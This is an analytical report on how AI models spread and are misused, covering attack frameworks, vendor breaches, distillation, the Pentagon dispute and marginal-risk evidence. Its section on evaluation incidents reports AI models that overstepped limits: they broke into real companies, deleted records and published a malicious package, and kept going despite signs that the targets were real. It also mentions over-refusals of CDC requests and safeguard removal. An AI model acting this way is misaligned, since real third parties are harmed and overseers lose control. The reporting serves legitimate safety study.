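Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor them, can use an agentic tool because the tool and the model are separate programs. Anthropic says that free frameworks such as PentAGI provide much of the software needed for an automated attack, and two of the groups it investigated used such frameworks. One group connected an open-source testing platform to models through software on its own system, and the platform searched websites for weaknesses and exploited them without supervision. How well such a framework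 works with a downloaded model depends partly on the model's cyber ability.

Victims and security companies can still discover local misuse from its effects. They may find malicious code or recover an attacker's server, and internet scans sometimes find self-hosted models that their owners have left exposed. But it is often hard to tell from an intrusion whether the attacker used a model, let alone which one.

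Differences in detection rates can distort the published record. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers carry out 200 operations with hosted models and 400 with local ones. Developers detect and report 30 per cent of the first group, and investigators identify 2 per cent of the second. The published record would contain 60 hosted cases and eight local ones. Hosted models would account for about 88 per cent of reported cases but only a third of actual operations. The true detection rates are unknown, so the shortage of reported cases involving local models is not evidence that such misuse is rare.

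## Partners through whom access or harm spreads

A developer that considers a model too dangerous to publish can still give a few partners access to it. Each partner adds staff, contractors, passwords and computer systems that the developer does not control, and an intruder needs to compromise only one of them to reach the model.

Suppose a developer has ten partners. Nine each have a 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider gain access within a year, and the tenth has a 20 per cent chance. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 27 per cent. Halving the risk at all nine safer partners lowers this only to 24 per cent, while halving it at the tenth lowers it to 18 per cent. But the developer may not know which partner is riskiest, because partners also depend on their own suppliers.

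Outside evaluators are natural targets because developers sometimes let them test models before release. METR (2026), an organisation that does such testing, reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near-misses and increased its spending on security. The stolen key worked only for models that were already public, so it was worth much less than a key for a restricted model would have been.

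### Outsiders and Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because the model could find and exploit software weaknesses. It gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, so they could strengthen their defences before attackers had anything similar. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that outsiders had been using the model since the day it was announced.

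Bloomberg described the group as a handful of people in a private online forum. Its report relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, and SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration corroborated the account. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from its knowledge of Anthropic's past practices. Some of that knowledge came from an earlier data theft at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models. If this is right, a breach at one supplier helped outsiders exploit access at another.

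Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, in a statement on 22 April. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had so far detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems. In that statement, Anthropic did not confirm that the group got in, or say whether it had noticed anything before Bloomberg's report or had since cut the group off. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access.

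The live demonstration makes the access likely, but it is weak evidence of what the group did at other times. Bloomberg's source said that the group used Mythos regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the users kept to simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them. That is plausible, but the users would have reason to say so whatever they had done. Only records of their requests, held by Anthropic or the vendor, could show whether it is true.

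The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights. Anthropic could no longer control who sent requests, but it could still end the access once it found the accounts or keys involved.

### Tests that reached real companies

A partner's mistake can also harm third parties even when nobody misuses the model. To find out whether a model can break into computers, developers have it attack simulated targets, usually with its cyber safeguards switched off so that the test measures its full ability. The test environment must then be isolated to protect everyone outside it. Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv, ran tests for Anthropic, Meta and Google in which the environment had an open connection to the internet.

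Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the fault most fully. The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one exercise, the fictional company also shared its name with a real website.

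| Model | Disclosed in 2026 | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | 30 July | Downloaded one company's user data in bulk and deleted records | Continued, assuming the company was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 30 July | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems | Continued, stating that the internet was simulated |
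| Anthropic research model | 30 July | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped late in the run |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 5 August | Exploited a weakness in another company's systems | Not disclosed at the time |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 September | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |
| Google's Gemini, three runs | 18 September | Guessed a password once and used credentials found online twice | Stopped, according to Google |

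In the Mythos 5 case, such harm spread to a security company unknown to the model. The model found setup instructions that told a fictional company's staff to install a package that did not exist, so it published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour. The security company installed it during a routine malware scan, and the model used the company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems.

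Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the intrusions when they happened. Anthropic began to search its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and reviewed 141,006 test runs. By 30 July it had reached two affected organisations, neither of which had detected the intrusions. Anthropic later found the Opus 4.6 case from January in a batch of records the search had missed. SecurityWeek names Irregular as the partner in all four of Anthropic's cases.

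Irregular and Anthropic share responsibility for the open connection. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have checked the connection beforehand or reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that live monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The open connection explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they attacked them or continued once there were signs that the targets were real.

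Anthropic changed its mind on this second question. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the models to behave as their developer intends. In September it also blamed the models for reading evidence in ways that justified continuing and for pursuing the task recklessly. It had restarted the models from partway through the recorded runs and altered the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the changes made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 became significantly less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped by itself in the original run but usually continued in the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

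Another case supports the view that the models were partly at fault. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfiguration cannot explain what it did.

Google judged its own model more favourably. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying that "the model acted appropriately" because it stopped when it recognised that the companies were real. Google likened the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems and rewards them for finding any. The comparison is weak because it depends on that invitation. Gemini also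 stopped only after it had entered three companies' systems. Stopping in all three cases is better evidence of restraint than stopping in one, but Anthropic's reruns suggest that a model may behave differently the next time.

Google also saw no need to tell the public because, by its account, the model had done no damage. The intrusions took place in May, Irregular told Google in late July, and Google publicly confirmed them on 18 September after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google said it had notified the three companies and the federal authorities, but it did not name the companies.

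Responsibility is hardest to divide between partner and model in Meta's case. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access, and Irregular's reply that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. The Information reported that the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. Without the records of the run, outsiders cannot judge whether the model had reason to think the company was part of the test.

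Several developers used the same evaluator, so a fault in its test environments affected all of them. Sharing an evaluator can help developers compare models and build expertise, but a developer that secures only its own systems remains exposed to faults in the evaluator's. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring but overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

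Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, and to monitor each run so that they can stop it if needed. They should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its intended target tends to look elsewhere. They should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than tell the model that it has no access. An instruction still applies if somebody leaves a connection open by mistake, when a claim of no access would be false.

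### Self-hosted models open to strangers

People who run downloaded models can also give others access by accident. Ollama, the program that made altered models easier to install, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. The security company SentinelOne and Censys, which scans the internet for reachable machines, searched for such installations over 293 days. They found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*.

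Fewer machines were open at any one time than that total suggests. The scans found 36 per cent of the hosts only once, and about 23,000 persistent hosts produced most of the observations. Strangers can use an exposed host for spam or fraud while its owner pays for the electricity. Nearly half of the hosts also advertised that their models could call other software, so a stranger might be able to reach the owner's files or programs.

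The researchers looked for signs of harmful purposes in *system prompts*, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, they could read these instructions in roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5 per cent of those could enable harmful activity. That amounts to about 1.9 per cent of all the models observed, but the total share of harmful models is unknown because the researchers could not read the instructions in the other three-quarters. SentinelLABS also counted 201 hosts with standard "uncensored" instructions, a figure it calls a lower bound for the same reason.

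Instructions also do not reliably show how a model is used. A model with harmless instructions may still answer a criminal's questions, particularly if someone has removed its refusals, and alarming instructions do not prove that a host has harmed anyone. The scans recorded how owners had set up their machines, not what people asked the models to do, so they cannot show how much abuse took place.

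The scans also could not establish who was responsible for many of the hosts. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16 to 19 per cent of them, depending on the method. A cloud company can disable a server it rents out, but there is often no equivalent for a computer in someone's home.

### Deployments sealed from the developer

Internet scans miss private installations that do not respond to outside requests. In an *on-premises* deployment, the customer runs the model on its own computers. A classified network also separates those computers from the public internet. The developer may then receive no requests, alerts or error reports. Anthropic says it receives none from the US Defense Department's use of Claude.

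A customer can keep its data private without sealing the model off completely. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Such monitoring helps the developer only if the developer can receive the warnings. A sealed installation could run the same kind of software, but the warnings would go to the customer.

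The developer therefore has to rely on a contract to learn much of what it would otherwise observe. The contract can define who may use the model and for what, and require the customer to keep records and report incidents. It can also allow inspections, or let the developer claim damages and withhold later versions after a breach. In the inequality used earlier for armed groups, damages and withheld versions raise *L*, what the customer loses by breaking the terms. Records and inspections raise *p*, the chance of discovery, but a list of forbidden uses by itself raises neither *L* nor *p*.

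A company can ask a court to enforce its contract only after it learns of a breach. In a sealed deployment the customer keeps the records, and on a classified network it may also decide who has the clearance to read them, so any inspection depends on evidence from the customer. Withholding later versions is also a limited penalty, because the installed model can keep working without them.

Contracts bind only the parties that sign them. If the customer gives a contractor access to the installation, the customer has to impose the same terms on that contractor, and the developer may have no way to check whether it did.

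## Recipients that act against the developer

Most of the misuse described so far harmed third parties. Recipients can also act against the developer by copying its model, joining a competitor, or using their own power to reject its terms.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a company copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. The company writes or generates many prompts that exercise the abilities it wants, such as programming, and sends them to the model, called the *teacher*. It discards the poor answers and trains another model, the *student*, on the rest.

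As the student works through one of the teacher's answers, it gives a probability to every word that could come next. The training software then calculates the student's error at that point as

loss = −ln(r)

where *r* is the probability that the student gave to the word the teacher actually used. If *r* is 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. If training raises *r* to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51. The software adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average loss over all the answers, and with enough varied examples the student also begins to answer new prompts much as the teacher would.

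The teacher can also grade the student's attempts against a list of criteria, so that further training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Or it can write the tasks the student practises on.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a company distils a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

### Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese companies

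On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports a total of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought | Evidence that Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request data traced to specific researchers |
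| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use | Request data, technical infrastructure, timing that matched the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for almost 80 per cent of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1 per cent, but the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind answers Claude had already completed, which is useful for training a model to reason. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

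Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It said the three companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. That reseller mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A single request might ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The purpose became clear only when variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

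Anthropic said it had high confidence in its findings, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. But it did not publish the request records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. It also did not explain how it separated the three companies' requests from those of the resellers' other customers. Data that pointed to particular employees is stronger evidence than the volume of traffic. An employee might also use Claude for ordinary programming, but that would not explain thousands of near-identical prompts.

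Anthropic's post includes no reply from the three companies. They could argue in their defence that distillation is common in the industry, and Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard practice begins. Fortune also wrote that Anthropic had accused the companies of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic names no law in its post and alleges only breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. If the companies did use fraudulent accounts, the defence is weaker, because a company that distils its own model has no need to hide its identity.

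OpenAI made a similar complaint the same month to the US House of Representatives' committee on China. According to the law and policy site Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. Just Security concluded that China's apparent efficiency gains had not come from engineering alone.

It is still unknown how much of those gains came from distillation. Anthropic said that the three companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, but it gave no measurement. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and some people take the progress of Chinese companies as proof that the restrictions have failed. Anthropic argued that distillation explains much of the progress, and that distilling on this scale itself requires advanced chips. It competes with the three companies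 and supports the restrictions, so it has two reasons to favour this explanation.

Anthropic responded by building classifiers designed to detect distillation across many accounts, and by sharing technical details with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It also tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a competitor's model without making them worse for customers. This may be difficult because clear, correct answers are useful to both customers and competitors.

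### What a copy keeps

A distilled model learns from the teacher model's answers, so it improves mainly in the areas the prompts cover. Training on thirteen million exchanges about coding and tool use could make a model much better at programming without giving it most of Claude's knowledge of medicine or history. The distilled model's size and earlier training also limit how much it can learn.

The filters and monitoring around Claude run on Anthropic's systems, so a model trained to copy Claude does not acquire them. Claude's trained refusals carry over only if the copier includes examples of them in the training data, and a copier who wants useful answers has little reason to do so. Training on helpful answers alone may even weaken refusals the model already had, as Qi and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models on ordinary datasets.

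Anthropic first said that illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards, then that they are "unlikely to retain" them. The more cautious claim is easier to defend, because Anthropic presented no tests of the three companies' models, and a copier can add its own safeguards. Anthropic itself thought that DeepSeek had used Claude's answers to train its models to steer away from topics the Chinese government censors, though that restriction does nothing to stop someone building a weapon.

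DeepSeek has published the weights of models such as DeepSeek-V3.1. If a published model contains abilities learned from Claude, neither DeepSeek nor Anthropic can withdraw them. Open-weight models can also help attackers find weaknesses in similar closed models, because an input that defeats one model's safeguards sometimes defeats another's.

### A customer bought by a competitor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose between AI models. OpenAI had worked with Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for nearly four years. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, announced that it would buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares. It completed the purchase in August, according to Shah and Kalia of Reuters. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. SpaceX and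 Cursor had already been training a model together for several months.

On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says this was the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI could cancel only within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. It also refused to supply Cursor with any future models. Cursor could choose an earlier end date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

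OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, citing the conduct of two companies that are now part of SpaceX. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission is the stronger reason because it came from Musk himself. SpaceX described the purchase as a way to advance its own AI, which confirms that it is a competitor but does not show that it would break the terms.

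This is a commercial conflict, not misuse. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule, and it praised Cursor's team and product. The withdrawal also benefits OpenAI, since programmers who want its models may move to Codex. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, describes the withdrawal as turning access to models into "a competitive instrument". OpenAI may sincerely distrust SpaceX and also have wanted to weaken a competitor.

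Programmers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own access keys, according to IDC. Cursor, which SpaceX owns, may therefore still handle some requests to OpenAI. But each of these programmers would have their own OpenAI account, and OpenAI could close one account without cutting off other Cursor users.

### A customer that rejects the terms

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has far more power over its suppliers than Cursor had over OpenAI. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its terms for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited mass surveillance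 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement.

The limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, another of its platforms. It told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The department held that military decisions belong to the government and that no supplier should be able to veto lawful operations. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered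 officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

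Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

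Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had become hostile in the press, had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, and had demanded a role in approving operations. In a later statement to the court, he said the last complaint referred to a meeting in which Anthropic said the department would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to either limit.

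### Two courts and two laws

The department relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that Lin ruled for the company on 26 March. But on 8 April, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the military obtains vital AI technology during a war.

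On 27 August the district court decided most of the case before it in Anthropic's favour. Judge Lin found that nobody any longer disputed Anthropic's claim that it has no access to Claude after deployment. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and it relied instead on a lack of trust in the company.

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process before imposing the penalties. She also found that the designation exceeded the department's authority under the law it had cited. She gave weight to an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Officials later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model. Lin did not question the department's right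 to choose another supplier.

The designation under the other law remained in force, and in early September Michael confirmed that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On 25 September the appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one.

In the majority opinion quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic acknowledged building restrictions into Claude that stop it doing certain tasks. He reasoned that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that the company would design a model to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but held that the law did not require a bad motive on Anthropic's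 part. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treats a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The ruling allows the department to remove Claude from its systems and to stop contractors from using it in defence work. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

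The two courts also focused on different stages of supply. Lin's findings about access concern a model that Anthropic has already delivered and can no longer change, while the majority in Washington was concerned with how Anthropic designs a model before delivery. Testing by the department reduces the risk from design but may not reveal every task that a new version would refuse. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, and the company worked with its partners to fix the problem. The incident supports the department's view that a model's restrictions can obstruct government work, but not its suspicion that Anthropic would do this on purpose.

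On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive, but three cases are few to base a forecast on.

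### Which cases resemble defection

Defection in Popovic's sense happens while the sponsor is still giving support. The alleged distillation of Claude comes closest in its effect, since the three companies would have used Anthropic's own product to compete with it. But Anthropic was not supporting them. It had refused to serve them, and if its claims are right, they gained access through fraudulent accounts, which is more like infiltration than defection. Anthropic also had little leverage over them, because a reseller with thousands of accounts loses almost nothing when one closes, and the gain from breaking the terms easily exceeds the expected penalty.

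Cursor did not defect from OpenAI either. Its owner changed, and OpenAI withdrew before accusing it of any breach. The violation by xAI that Musk admitted is closer to defection, though a customer breaking a supplier's terms of service is very different from a rebel group attacking its sponsor. OpenAI did have leverage over Cursor, because it could cancel their contract and Cursor's customers wanted its models.

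In the Pentagon dispute, each side could see the other as the disobedient party. The department was paying for a service, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of "betrayal" when it refused to supply that service on his terms. Anthropic could see the department as a recipient that would not accept limits on a dangerous capability. But the department stated its demand openly during a negotiation, and refusing a supplier's terms is not defection. Anthropic could decline to sign but lacked the leverage to make a customer with other suppliers accept the limits. It had to go to court to challenge the penalties for its refusal.

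## How much harm released models have added

Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over who controls a model in use. Nobody has that control over a published model, so the question is how much harm its release causes other people.

### The test of marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out steps for assessing marginal risk. An assessor first names a specific threat, then works out how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defences cope with it. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was too thin to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

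A simple formula sets out the comparison:

added harm = (N₁ × s₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × s₀ × h₀)

*N* is the number of attempts to do harm, *s* the share that succeed and *h* the average harm per success. The subscript 1 marks the world with the release and 0 the world without it.

In an invented example, criminals without the model would try 1,000 frauds, of which 2 per cent would succeed, with a loss of $5,000 each and $100,000 in total. With the model they try 1,500 and 3 per cent succeed, so the total loss is $225,000 and the release has added $125,000 of harm. But if banks use the same model to catch fraud and the success rate falls to 1 per cent, the total is $75,000, and the release has reduced harm even though criminals made more attempts.

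Tests of a model's ability mainly help estimate *s*₁, and records of attempted misuse mainly help estimate *N*₁. Only evidence about victims shows the total harm. Nobody can observe what the same people would have done without the release, so any estimate of marginal risk rests partly on judgement.

### Sexual abuse imagery

For child sexual abuse material, the ability to generate images is closely tied to harm, because generating one is already a crime in many countries. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and works to remove such material, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It put about 65 per cent of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under British law.

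Altered open image models played a large part in the early growth of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 20,254 AI-generated images that users of one dark-web forum had posted in a month, and judged 2,978 of them criminal. Offenders relied heavily on Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download. They could legally obtain everything they needed and make the images offline, where no company could detect the activity. Some fine-tuned models on pictures of particular children, including victims of past abuse, to produce new images of them.

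The rise in videos from 13 to 3,440 doesn't measure the harm that open models added, because video generators of every kind improved over that period, offenders also use hosted models, and the IWF can count only what its analysts find. In January 2026, for example, the IWF reported criminal images of girls that appeared to have been made with Grok, xAI's hosted assistant. Even so, the case for added harm is clearest in this domain. Photo-editing software already let a skilled person fake such images one at a time, but open models let unskilled people make thousands.

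### Terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists using the internet, ran the first pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on its list. Each request came in three versions, one with an openly harmful purpose, one with no stated purpose and one in which the user claimed to be a researcher.

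About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. Models complied with 17 per cent of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42 per cent of those that claimed to be research. They refused 57 per cent of all requests outright and answered another 15 per cent after warning of the danger.

Third parties had altered two of the models in the sample to remove their safety training, and these complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. The harm from alteration depends on how much these models differ from their originals, and many models in the pilot already helped without being altered. Closed models were not consistently safer either. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, followed closely by MiniMax, a Chinese model.

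Tech Against Terrorism tested for uplift by running equivalent web searches and grading how the models' answers differed from what a competent person would find in a similar time. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources, and nine gave accurate material that someone could act on. One such answer was enough to count a model, so these figures don't measure how often models gave them.

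Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures lower bounds because each test was one written question and one answer, whereas a real user could persist after a refusal. That is a fair point about refusals, but the grading may make the figures too high, because an answer that looks useful to an expert can still fail a beginner who tries to follow it, and the pilot did not test people. A demonstration by the security company Mindgard has the same weakness. In September 2026 the company spent a week getting round the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot. According to CBS News, the model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons, but this does not show that they would work.

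By July 2026, the organisation's incident tracker held more than 30 cases in which AI had served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. They involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The death toll includes people whom the attackers might have killed without AI. The figures also don't separate open-weight models from hosted ones, so they are evidence about AI in general.

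### Biology and the gpt-oss study

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to estimate the danger of its open-weight model gpt-oss before publishing it. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to solve capture-the-flag exercises.

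Even after this training, the model scored below OpenAI's hosted model o3, which was itself below the level of danger that OpenAI calls "High". It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what people could already download. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The comparison with o3 gives an idea of how dangerous gpt-oss could be, but it does not settle the marginal risk. People who use o3 face refusals, monitoring and bans, so a somewhat weaker model without these safeguards could still help someone whom OpenAI would have stopped. The comparison with other open models comes closer to measuring marginal risk, though small increases across successive releases can still add up to a large one.

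The study's result also dates from 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025 and had treated as High in biology as a precaution. GLM-5.2's safeguards also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison. Overall ability is an imperfect guide to ability in biology, but OpenAI's reassurance about gpt-oss is no longer a substitute for assessing the models that people can download now.

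Harm in this domain is still only predicted. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) treat the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as still to come and make nine predictions about how it may occur.

### Kimi K3 and the lag behind closed models

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested the model's ability to attack computer systems and published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

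In one test, evaluators gave Kimi K3 initial access to a simulated company network for a 32-step attack. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, TechInformed reports, and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate set of 41 tasks, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 achieved a full exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Leading American models did so on 20 of the tasks, according to The Decoder.

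The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". The simulated network was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders, so the result is weaker evidence about companies whose staff would notice an intruder. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

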